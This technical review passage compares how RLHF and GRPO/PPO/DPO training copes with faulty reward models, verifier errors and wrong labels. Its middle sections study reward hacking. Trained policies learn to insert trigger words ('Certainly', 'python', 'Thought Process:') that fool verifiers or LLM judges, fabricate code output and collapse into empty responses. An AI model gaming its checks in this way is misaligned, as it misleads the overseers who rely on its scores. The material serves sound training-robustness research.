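In the example with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, retraining the reward model once, halfway to the old peak, raises the reward at that peak from 1.36 to 2.30. This estimate is optimistic, since $a$ and $b$ may change between stages and the formula must fail for very short stages. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining on simulated preferences. Overoptimisation and the gains from retraining both shrank over successive rounds. Restarting each round from the original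 policy was reliable, while policies that carried on from an overoptimised round often failed to recover.

Off-policy corrected reward modelling avoids the cost of new labels. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the old pairs but give each pair a weight based on how likely the current policy is to write it:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

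Training then continues with the new reward model, and the current policy becomes the reference for the KL penalty. The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference responses, judged by an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The rounds include the first one, which uses the original reward model.

| Policy and task | DPO | PPO | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
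| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3% | 64.9% (GRPO) | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Three rounds beat ordinary PPO or GRPO in every row, by 3 to 28 points. On summaries, two rounds were enough to beat the ordinary method, with a third fewer training samples. Only the first row is an average over several seeds, so the 28-point gap may partly reflect an unlucky PPO run.

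Much of the improvement seems to come from moving the KL reference. In a separate single-seed comparison on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with only the reference moved won 67.5%, and three rounds of the full method won 71.7%. Weakening the KL penalty helped PPO but did not match the full method. The weights may contribute little, because Ackermann and colleagues flattened them heavily to keep training stable. At their settings, a pair that became $e^{100}$ times less likely still keeps about 90% of its weight. A developer could therefore try moving the reference first, which requires no new reward model or labels.

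## When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers sometimes accept wrong responses (false positives) and reject right ones (false negatives), though developers often expect them to be harder to exploit than learned reward models. The damage depends more on whether the policy can learn to cause these errors than on how often they occur.

### How often verifiers err

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested several on maths problems. At least 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they rejected 7% to 14% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of right answers. *TinyV* (2026) examined 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct, most often differing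 from the reference answer in language, format or notation.

A checker's settings can matter as much as the choice of software. Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in equivalent forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2, and ran them through four configurations of widely used maths verifiers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Xin also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

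Unit tests tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong programs, because they try only some of the possible inputs. Rajan (2026) searched for known-wrong patches that would still pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Stricter tests can reject correct programs instead. In the same study, a language model wrote replacement tests, but 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the reference patch.

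Models used as verifiers are the least predictable kind. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a rule-based checker and a language model judge on MATH-500 in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges on responses that contained only a punctuation mark or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:". Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average and GPT-4o 14.6%. Other models reject too many right answers. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

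Nearly all these rates come from fixed sets of responses, and they can change as the policy changes. In one study in the survey, a verifier working without reference answers caught 68% of wrong responses from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. It rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

### How random errors weaken the GRPO signal

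Random errors are the easiest to analyse. Their probability depends only on whether the response is right, so the policy can't learn to trigger or avoid them. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how these errors affect GRPO.

Let $\delta_{\text{FP}}$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong response and $\delta_{\text{FN}}$ the probability that it rejects a right one. A right response earns an average reward of $1-\delta_{\text{FN}}$ and a wrong one earns $\delta_{\text{FP}}$. The difference is Youden's J:

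$$J = 1 - \delta_{\text{FN}} - \delta_{\text{FP}}$$

If a share $p$ of the rollouts is right, the average reward $q$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ are

$$q = \delta_{\text{FP}} + Jp, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

GRPO subtracts the average, which doesn't affect the difference between right and wrong rollouts, and divides by the standard deviation. The expected gap between their advantages is therefore

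$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{right}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the verifier has 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, and half the rollouts are correct. Then J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the standard deviation is √0.24, or about 0.49. Dividing J by the standard deviation gives a gap of about 1.22. A perfect verifier would give 1/0.5 = 2.0, so these errors shrink the gap by about 39%.

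Every accepted response gets an advantage of 1.22, and every rejected one gets −0.82. The verifier rejects three in ten correct responses, which makes them less probable, and accepts one in ten wrong responses, which makes them more probable. Over many rollouts, the positive and negative advantages partly cancel, leaving an average of +0.61 for correct responses and −0.61 for wrong ones.

The survey gives both error rates for three verifiers, which is enough to calculate J:

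| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, calibration sets | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

Rad and colleagues then follow the share of right responses to one prompt through training. In the simplest version, with only one kind of right response and one kind of wrong response, it changes at the rate

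$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If J is positive, accuracy rises towards 100% no matter how small J is. If J is zero, as with a verifier that accepts 40% of right responses and 40% of wrong ones, accuracy has no tendency to change. If J is negative, accuracy falls to zero. On this account, random errors slow training down but don't change where it ends, as long as J stays positive.

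A KL penalty changes that conclusion, because it holds the policy at a point where the reward signal and the penalty balance. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that this point is lower when the rewards contain random errors. Leaving out a small stabilising constant, their formula for the final success rate $p^*$ is

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{J}{\beta\,\sigma(p^*)}$$

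where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's success rate. For a prompt the reference model solves half the time, a strong penalty with $\beta = 1$ stops training at about 77% with the verifier from the example and near 100% with a perfect one. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, both are practically 100%. A penalty that weak should therefore cost little at the end point, and a limited number of training steps is a likelier reason for lost accuracy.

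### False positives against false negatives

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They treated the unit tests as correct and flipped their verdicts at random. Each run used groups of eight, no KL penalty and 1,410 updates, and the results are averages over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training |
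|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J mattered as predicted. The runs with errors were still behind when training stopped, so it is unknown whether they would have caught up.

At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues suggest that this fits their result on late training, but that result points the other way. It says that accuracy approaches 100% faster when there are no false negatives. Their formula for the gap offers a better explanation, because $\sigma$ depends on how many rollouts are right:

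| Share of rollouts that are right | Gap with 70% false negatives | Gap with 70% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 87% | 0.68 | 1.55 |

When correct responses are rare, a verifier with only false negatives accepts very few responses, but all of them are correct, and dividing by the small standard deviation of the rewards gives each one a large advantage. The table assumes very large groups. With groups of eight and 13% accuracy, about 73% of groups would contain no accepted response and so produce no gradient. This reduces the benefit over false positives from more than double to roughly a quarter.

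According to the same table, false negatives should do more harm than false positives when the policy is usually right. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found this order when training small Qwen2.5 models on the easier GSM8K problems. Generating more rollouts per prompt had sharply diminishing returns and did not close the gap with error-free training. This is evidence against using extra rollouts to make up for a poor verifier, but it doesn't show whether more updates would help.

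Other experiments give mixed results, so it isn't safe to assume that one kind of random error is generally worse. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks with correct rewards, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives. In the arithmetic experiments described below, random false positives harmed a Qwen model slightly more than false negatives did, but harmed an OLMo model clearly less.

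J also doesn't measure how errors are spread across a group. The survey cites work by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) in which reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the error-free run. Flipping just 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, even though J was higher. One likely reason is that a group of eight correct responses gives no gradient if its rewards are all accurate or all reversed. If each reward instead has a 10% chance of being flipped, 57% of such groups get mixed rewards, and a correct response that is the only one rejected in its group gets an advantage of −2.65.

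### Errors the policy can learn to cause

Systematic errors depend on what a response contains, so the policy can change how often they happen. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a variant of GRPO with four responses per problem and 500 updates. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems.

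| Verifier during training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, 50% false negatives | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Random, 50% false positives | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
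| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected right answers in a common format, the policy stopped using that format and then learned arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Training was also only delayed when the verifier rejected every answer in English, which meant close to 100% false negatives at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Training can recover only if the policy has some way to get right answers accepted. If a verifier rejects every answer to a whole category of questions, the policy can't learn anything from that category.

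False positives led to two worse outcomes. With the "Certainly" error, accuracy rose and then plateaued. The policy learned to open with the word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but once the verifier accepted nearly every response, the rewards in a group were all alike and gave no further gradient. With the "python" error, accuracy collapsed. The policy wrote Python-like code instead of adding the word to its usual solution, and it made up the output because it couldn't run the code. The verifier rewarded every such response, and the policy unlearned the arithmetic it could already do.

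These patterns held across three seeds, two other GRPO variants and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. However, they come from artificial errors on one arithmetic task, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

A verifier that accepts anything containing "python" makes few errors if the policy seldom writes the word, so its J is close to 1. By the end of training, the policy writes it almost every time, the verifier accepts nearly all wrong responses, and J is close to zero. J therefore depends on both the verifier and the policy, and a measurement at the start of training applies only to the starting policy.

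To find what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They take all the responses that contain the trigger, calculate each one's advantage with a perfect verifier, and average the results. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are right more often than others to the same problem. They then ran 51 training runs on OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger, all phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's responses. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

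| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The two phrases at about 12% would give the verifier similar error rates at the start, but only the "reason step by" run collapsed, with the policy learning to repeat the prompt instead of answering. The "to the result" run reached a plateau. That phrase belongs in a normal solution, and the policy kept doing the sums. The "let me verify" run ended almost as well as training with a perfect verifier, because the phrase was rare and associated with wrong answers, and the phrase faded before the policy learned to exploit it.

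Learning the trigger competes with learning the task. A response with the trigger always earns a reward of 1, but so does a right answer, so the trigger stops being an advantage once the policy is usually right. A phrase that occurs in 12.8% of responses appears in about 42% of groups of four, compared with about 22% for a phrase that occurs in 5.9%, so the policy has more early chances to learn the more common phrase. The policy also learns a less reliable trigger more slowly. When the verifier accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy did not exploit the error.

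A verifier with a lower error rate can produce a worse result. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the verifier that accepted approximate answers, so that the wrong answers it accepted were either all too high or all too low. This verifier made strictly fewer errors at the start, but accuracy ended up lower, especially for OLMo. This is likely because one-sided errors pull the policy away from the right answer, while errors on both sides leave it centered there.

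The effect of a verifier error also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so the error that ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

Real verifiers show the same range of outcomes. According to Gupta and Joshi, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that 94% of a policy's outputs became "Thought Process:" in a run with a language model judge. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), five of ten runs against a judge collapsed on maths problems, mostly into empty responses. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a code model trained on the incomplete tests of MBPP, a set of short programming problems. According to the survey, this added 8.4 points of training reward but did not change accuracy on held-out problems. The share of false positives stayed flat, even though each faulty test accepted the same wrong programs every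 time. A mistake in one problem's tests is hard to exploit on other problems, whereas an opening phrase that fools a judge works on every prompt.

### Gains from random rewards

Random rewards can raise a model's accuracy, but the effect depends on the model. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had nothing to do with its answers. Gupta and Joshi report that its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so the theory predicts no improvement. Llama and OLMo models trained the same way improved little or got worse.

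Researchers disagree about why random rewards can improve a model. Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping in the GRPO objective. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 10% stops contributing to upward updates once it reaches 12%, while one at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Random rewards can therefore strengthen a model's existing habits, such as Qwen2.5-Math's useful habit of reasoning in code. Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small to matter. They also report gains on some non-Qwen models, which they attribute to the strength of the starting model.

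Leaked test questions are a third possibility. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The improvement from random rewards also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. Whatever the mechanism, these gains are better evidence about one family of models and an old benchmark than about how well GRPO copes with errors. In the coding runs of Rad and colleagues, training with a J of zero improved accuracy by only 0.6 points.

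### Wrong reference answers

*Spurious Rewards* also trained on wrong answers instead of correct ones, and reported results on MATH-500 within 5 points of training on correct answers. The answers labelled as wrong came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and had been rejected by an automatic check. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked them by using GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem and GPT-5 to compare the labels with those lists. This identified 16.4% of the labels as right, either because the problem had more than one answer or because the automatic check had missed an equivalent form. A manual inspection of 100 random cases found no errors in the final procedure.

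After removing those labels, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the remaining 12,769 problems. Compared with training on correct labels, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another mathematics competition. The policy did about as well when rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so it had probably learned little from the wrong labels beyond the format. Mixing in correct labels made the average drop in accuracy smaller. It was 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong and 9.8 with all of them wrong.

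Zhu and Kang also trained five modified algorithms with half the labels wrong. The changes included different clipping, replacing groups whose rewards were identical, and one of the corrections from Cai and colleagues. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points across all the benchmarks, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct labels.

Real mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions to be translated into database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected version.

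A wrong label harms training through the same quantity J, calculated for a single prompt. Suppose the reference answer to the pen prompt is mistakenly £24, and the policy answers £8 in 40% of its rollouts, £24 in 30% and something else in the rest. The verifier rejects every correct response and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J for this prompt is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, and GRPO trains the policy to answer £24. If the label were £517, no rollout would match it, every reward would be zero and the prompt would have no effect. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* bases its analysis on this distinction, since a wrong label influences training only if the policy can produce that answer. Zhu and Kang took their wrong labels from the same model they trained, so it could produce many of them easily. The model's average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong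 labels than with the correct ones.

### How far the results agree

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports much more tolerance. The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on 2,048 problems, after replacing some of the reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels wrong, results for most combinations of model and subject stayed close to those with correct labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. Llama models in both subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, did worse once half the labels were wrong.

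Rahman and colleagues trace the difference to what a model learned before reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, Llama reached high training rewards sooner than Qwen, but its reasoning more often failed to support its answers, which suggests that Llama was memorising the answers. It also fitted wrong labels almost as fast as right ones. To test this explanation, they trained a Llama base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. This model improved even with 70% of labels wrong, while the standard instruction-tuned version did not.

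Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the disagreement in this literature to the type of error. Random flips did little harm to Qwen2.5-7B in PPO experiments by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), even when they affected 40% of questions. Labels based on the model's own mistakes did more harm. The type of error can't explain the difference between Zhu and Kang's results and those of Rahman and colleagues, because both studies used the model's own mistakes.

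Part of the disagreement is about what counts as tolerance. Zhu and Kang measure how much performance drops compared with training on correct labels, while Rahman and colleagues often ask whether a model still improves. When the possible gain is large, a model can do worse than it would with correct labels and still improve. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, gained about 30 points on MATH-500 from training on eight correctly labelled problems, so it could lose 5 of those points and still keep most of the benefit.

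The way the two studies sample test answers may account for more of the difference between their results. Rahman and colleagues sample at a temperature of 1, which draws tokens from the model's full probabilities, while Zhu and Kang always take the most probable token. Training that makes a policy more decisive raises scores at temperature 1 even if the policy learns no mathematics. This effect can be large. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, a Qwen model without any training scored 20.6% at temperature 1 and 53.3% at 0.6.

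The training problems also differed. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved between one and fifteen times in sixteen attempts, so the model could already solve every training problem some of the time. If some of their replacement answers were right, as some were in the dataset that Zhu and Kang cleaned, the true share of wrong labels was lower than stated. No experiment has varied sampling, problem selection and label checking separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

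The two studies conflict less at the error rates a developer is likely to accept. At 10% wrong labels, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points, which Rahman and colleagues could reasonably describe as close to the original. Neither result justifies using mostly wrong labels. Zhu and Kang's cleaning also doesn't overturn the random-reward result, because that result didn't depend on labels.

### Correcting for known error rates

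A developer who knows the rates of random errors can correct the rewards on average, as robust DPO does for flipped labels. The expected reward is $\delta_{\text{FP}}$ for a wrong response and $\delta_{\text{FP}} + J$ for a right one, so the *backward* correction of Cai and colleagues subtracts the first term and divides by J:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \delta_{\text{FP}}}{J}$$

where $\tilde r$ is the verifier's reward. In the example with 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, an accepted response gets 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.6 ≈ −0.17. Right responses then average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.

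GRPO's standardisation cancels any uniform shift or scaling of the rewards, including this correction. Cai et al. and El Mansouri et al. therefore apply their corrections after standardising.

The *forward* correction needs only the false-negative rate. In the gradient, it weights accepted responses by $\delta_{\text{FN}}$ and rejected ones by $-(1-\delta_{\text{FN}})$, which are 0.3 and −0.7 in the example. Right responses then have an average weight of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and wrong ones have an average weight of 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6, which is −J. The expected update therefore points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier, but is J times as large. The forward correction is also steadier than the backward one when J is small, because it doesn't divide by J. At a J of 0.1, the backward correction would multiply every reward, and the noise in it, by ten.

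A developer can estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending some of the rejected responses to a second verifier. Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck about 10% of the responses that their rules rejected. In Gupta and Joshi's tests with artificial false negatives that depended on the answer's format, the model scored 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding, using reward models whose error rates they had estimated from labelled examples.

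Some of this benefit may come from larger updates. If error rates are the same everywhere and the method does not divide by the standard deviation, the correction leaves the gradient's expected direction unchanged and mainly changes its length. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in learning rate. A fair test would compare the corrected method with uncorrected GRPO at GRPO's best learning rate. Other settings can matter as much. El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of up to 30.7 points from random flips, but they turned off the clip, and the survey notes that a short run with the clip restored raised the score by about 6 points.

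Both corrections assume that the verifier's error rates are the same for every prompt, and wrong reference answers break that assumption. J is close to 1 for a correctly labelled prompt but negative for a prompt whose wrong label the policy can match. A correction based on the average rates treats both prompts alike, so it can't reverse the update on the mislabelled one. Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction didn't help even when they gave it the true share of wrong labels, and it made one model significantly worse on the database task.

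Errors that the policy learns to trigger cause a different problem, because the error rates change during training. If a trigger appears in 5% of wrong responses at first, the backward correction divides by about 0.95 and makes almost no difference. Once the policy always uses the trigger, J is near zero and dividing by it is useless. Nobody has tested either correction against errors of this kind.

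In that case, the policy needs rewards from a better verifier. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty verifier and a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to make learning slower instead of letting it plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on one step in two. The policy usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Once it did, the faulty verifier accepted every answer and contributed no gradient, so all further learning came from the steps with the perfect verifier.

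False negatives take less compute to fix in the verifier itself. *TinyV* uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck only the responses that the rules have rejected. According to the survey's summary, this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer. But the second model can accept wrong answers that the rules had correctly rejected, and its false-positive rate is unreported. A developer who adds a model like this may replace errors that slow training with errors that the policy can exploit.

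## How the methods compare on the same faulty signal

Finding out which method degrades most would require training all the methods on the same signal, once with a known fault and once without it. No published study appears to do this for PPO, DPO and GRPO together, and the existing two-way comparisons don't establish a ranking. GRPO fell sooner and slightly further than PPO in one large collapse, but elsewhere their order varies by model. DPO is about as robust as PPO to randomly chosen bad preference pairs, but probably less robust to bad pairs chosen to do damage.

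*BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) comes closest to a three-way test. The researchers trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, to write less biased text with PPO, GRPO and the DPO variant IPO. PPO and GRPO used a small reward model whose scores had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with an independent measure of attacks on identity groups. GRPO did best on every benchmark. But IPO learned from prepared preference pairs instead of the reward model, so it faced different errors. The researchers also did not test a more accurate reward model, and GRPO might have done best with that too.

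Reddy and colleagues blame PPO's critic, whose loss barely fell during training. They also note that PPO's reward fluctuated about twice as much as GRPO's, with a standard deviation of 0.143 against 0.067. However, GRPO sampled four responses per prompt. If its logged reward is the average of those four, the averaging alone would halve the standard deviation, assuming the scores are independent.

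### PPO and GRPO with one faulty reward model

The most direct comparison of PPO and GRPO is in *VRPO*, by Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen3-8B on 80,000 real dialogues to handle service conversations on topics such as insurance, deliveries and loans. The reward model was the same size and was trained on 36,000 labelled examples. GPT-4o then talked to each checkpoint and graded it on completing the task, covering the details of the request and replying fluently. The table shows the average of the three grades, in per cent. Their own method, also called VRPO, is PPO with a strengthened critic. In another run, they strengthened the reward model in the same way instead.

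| Training step | GRPO | PPO | PPO, strengthened reward model | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.87 | 85.87 | 85.87 | 85.87 |
| 50 | 83.63 | 88.17 | 85.47 | 88.13 |
| 100 | 48.10 | 81.40 | 81.00 | 88.07 |
| 150 | 39.10 | 52.40 | 55.53 | 85.33 |
| 200 | 36.27 | 48.07 | 49.77 | 83.77 |
| End | 36.17 | 40.13 | 47.67 | 83.80 |

PPO and GRPO both collapsed, GRPO about 50 steps sooner. Their responses grew much longer as they collapsed, while VRPO's stayed almost the same length. The reward model evidently overrated long replies, so the collapse was due to overoptimisation rather than random error. The final four-point gap between PPO and GRPO means little, since both policies were close to useless by then.

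VRPO changes the critic in two ways. It squeezes the critic's input $x$ into a compressed, deliberately noisy representation $z$ and penalises the amount of information that gets through. It also adds a language loss, which keeps the critic's features tied to the meaning of the text by making them predict tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} = \big(V(z) - R\big)^2 + \beta_z\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}$$

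Here $R$ is the return that the critic tries to predict, and $\beta_z$ sets the strength of the compression.

It isn't clear why a better critic should help with this fault. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic supplies only a baseline, and a baseline that depends only on the text so far doesn't change the expected gradient. If the reward model favors length, PPO with a perfect critic still learns to write longer responses, perhaps faster because the gradient is less noisy. The critic can filter the reward only when $\lambda$ is below 1, because its predictions then replace part of the outcome. VRPO may instead help by moving the policy more slowly. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model would help separate the two explanations.

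The methods also compare differently at their best checkpoints than at their last ones. PPO reached 88.17 at step 50, as good as any score VRPO achieved, so a developer who tested the policy every 50 steps and stopped in time would have done just as well with plain PPO. GRPO scored below the starting model at every checkpoint.

There are several reasons for caution. The dialogue dataset is private, the table shows one run per method, and Zhu and colleagues set out to show that critics matter, so they had more reason to tune VRPO than the baselines. GPT-4o's average grade for fluency and appropriateness was close to that of human annotators (4.51 against 4.53 out of 5), but the two may still have disagreed about individual dialogues. They also didn't run the methods with an accurate reward. The collapse is much too large to be a quirk of GPT-4o's grading, but the difference in timing between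 PPO and GRPO might not appear in a second run.

### Wrong answer labels and GRPO's normalisation

Zhu and colleagues also trained on public maths and science problems with unreliable answer labels. The starting model answered each problem five times, and its most common answer became the label. For maths, they kept only problems on which at least three answers matched. The wrong labels are therefore answers that the policy already tends to give, the kind that Zhu and Kang found damaging. The table gives average percentage accuracy on seven tests.

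| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | PPO | Dr. GRPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 22.37 | 14.41 | 20.60 | 23.65 | 25.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.78 | 32.43 | 32.51 | 32.19 | 34.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.64 | 35.19 | 34.55 | 36.59 | 38.14 |

PPO beat GRPO by six points on the Qwen2.5 model, but the two were within a point of each other on both Qwen3 models. On Llama-3.1-8B, where only 42% of the training labels were right, GRPO averaged 23.9% on the four maths tests and PPO 22.8%, both below the starting model's average.

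The Dr. GRPO column matters most for a developer deciding whether to use a critic. Like GRPO, Dr. GRPO has no critic, yet it beat GRPO by nine points and PPO by three on the Qwen2.5 model. The missing critic therefore can't be the whole reason for GRPO's fall. Dr. GRPO differs from GRPO in that it doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by response length. Dividing by the standard deviation could plausibly do harm here. If one response in a group of eight matches a wrong label, its advantage is 2.65 under GRPO and 0.875 without the division. In an evenly split group, a response that matches its label gets 1 under GRPO and 0.5 without the division, so GRPO gives the lone match relatively more weight.

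This evidence is still thin. On the Qwen3-1.7B model, Dr. GRPO did no better than GRPO. The average also weights tests of very different sizes equally, so just one of the 30 questions on the 2024 AIME moves the average by about half a point.

### Random flips under PPO

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested PPO with a much simpler fault. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems, with $\lambda = 1$, no KL penalty and four responses per question. They reversed the rewards of all four responses for a random share of questions. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85% with accurate rewards and 72.02% with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, but training failed when the share reached 50%.

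PPO's critic probably deserves little credit for this. Let $f$ be the share of questions flipped. In GRPO, reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage $A$, so the average advantage is

$$(1-f)\,A + f\,(-A) = (1-2f)\,A$$

With PPO at $\lambda = 1$, the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong responses shrinks by the same factor, $1-2f$, which is Youden's J for symmetric flips. At 40% flips, both methods keep a fifth of the signal, which still favors right responses, and at 50% they keep none. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that GRPO and Dr. GRPO also keep improving on the reference model under random flips if J is positive.

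The two methods do differ on questions that the policy always gets right. In GRPO, all four responses get the same reward, flipped or not, so the question provides no learning signal. PPO's critic learns to predict 0.6, so a correct response gets an advantage of +0.4 when its reward is intact and −0.6 when it is flipped. These advantages average to zero but add noise. GRPO should therefore handle flips that cover a whole question at least as well as PPO.

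Lv and colleagues argue that flipping individual rewards would only slow PPO down, with little effect on the final result. In the GRPO runs of Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, flipping individual rewards did more harm than reversing the rewards for whole groups. This could reflect a real difference between the methods, but the tasks and models also differ.

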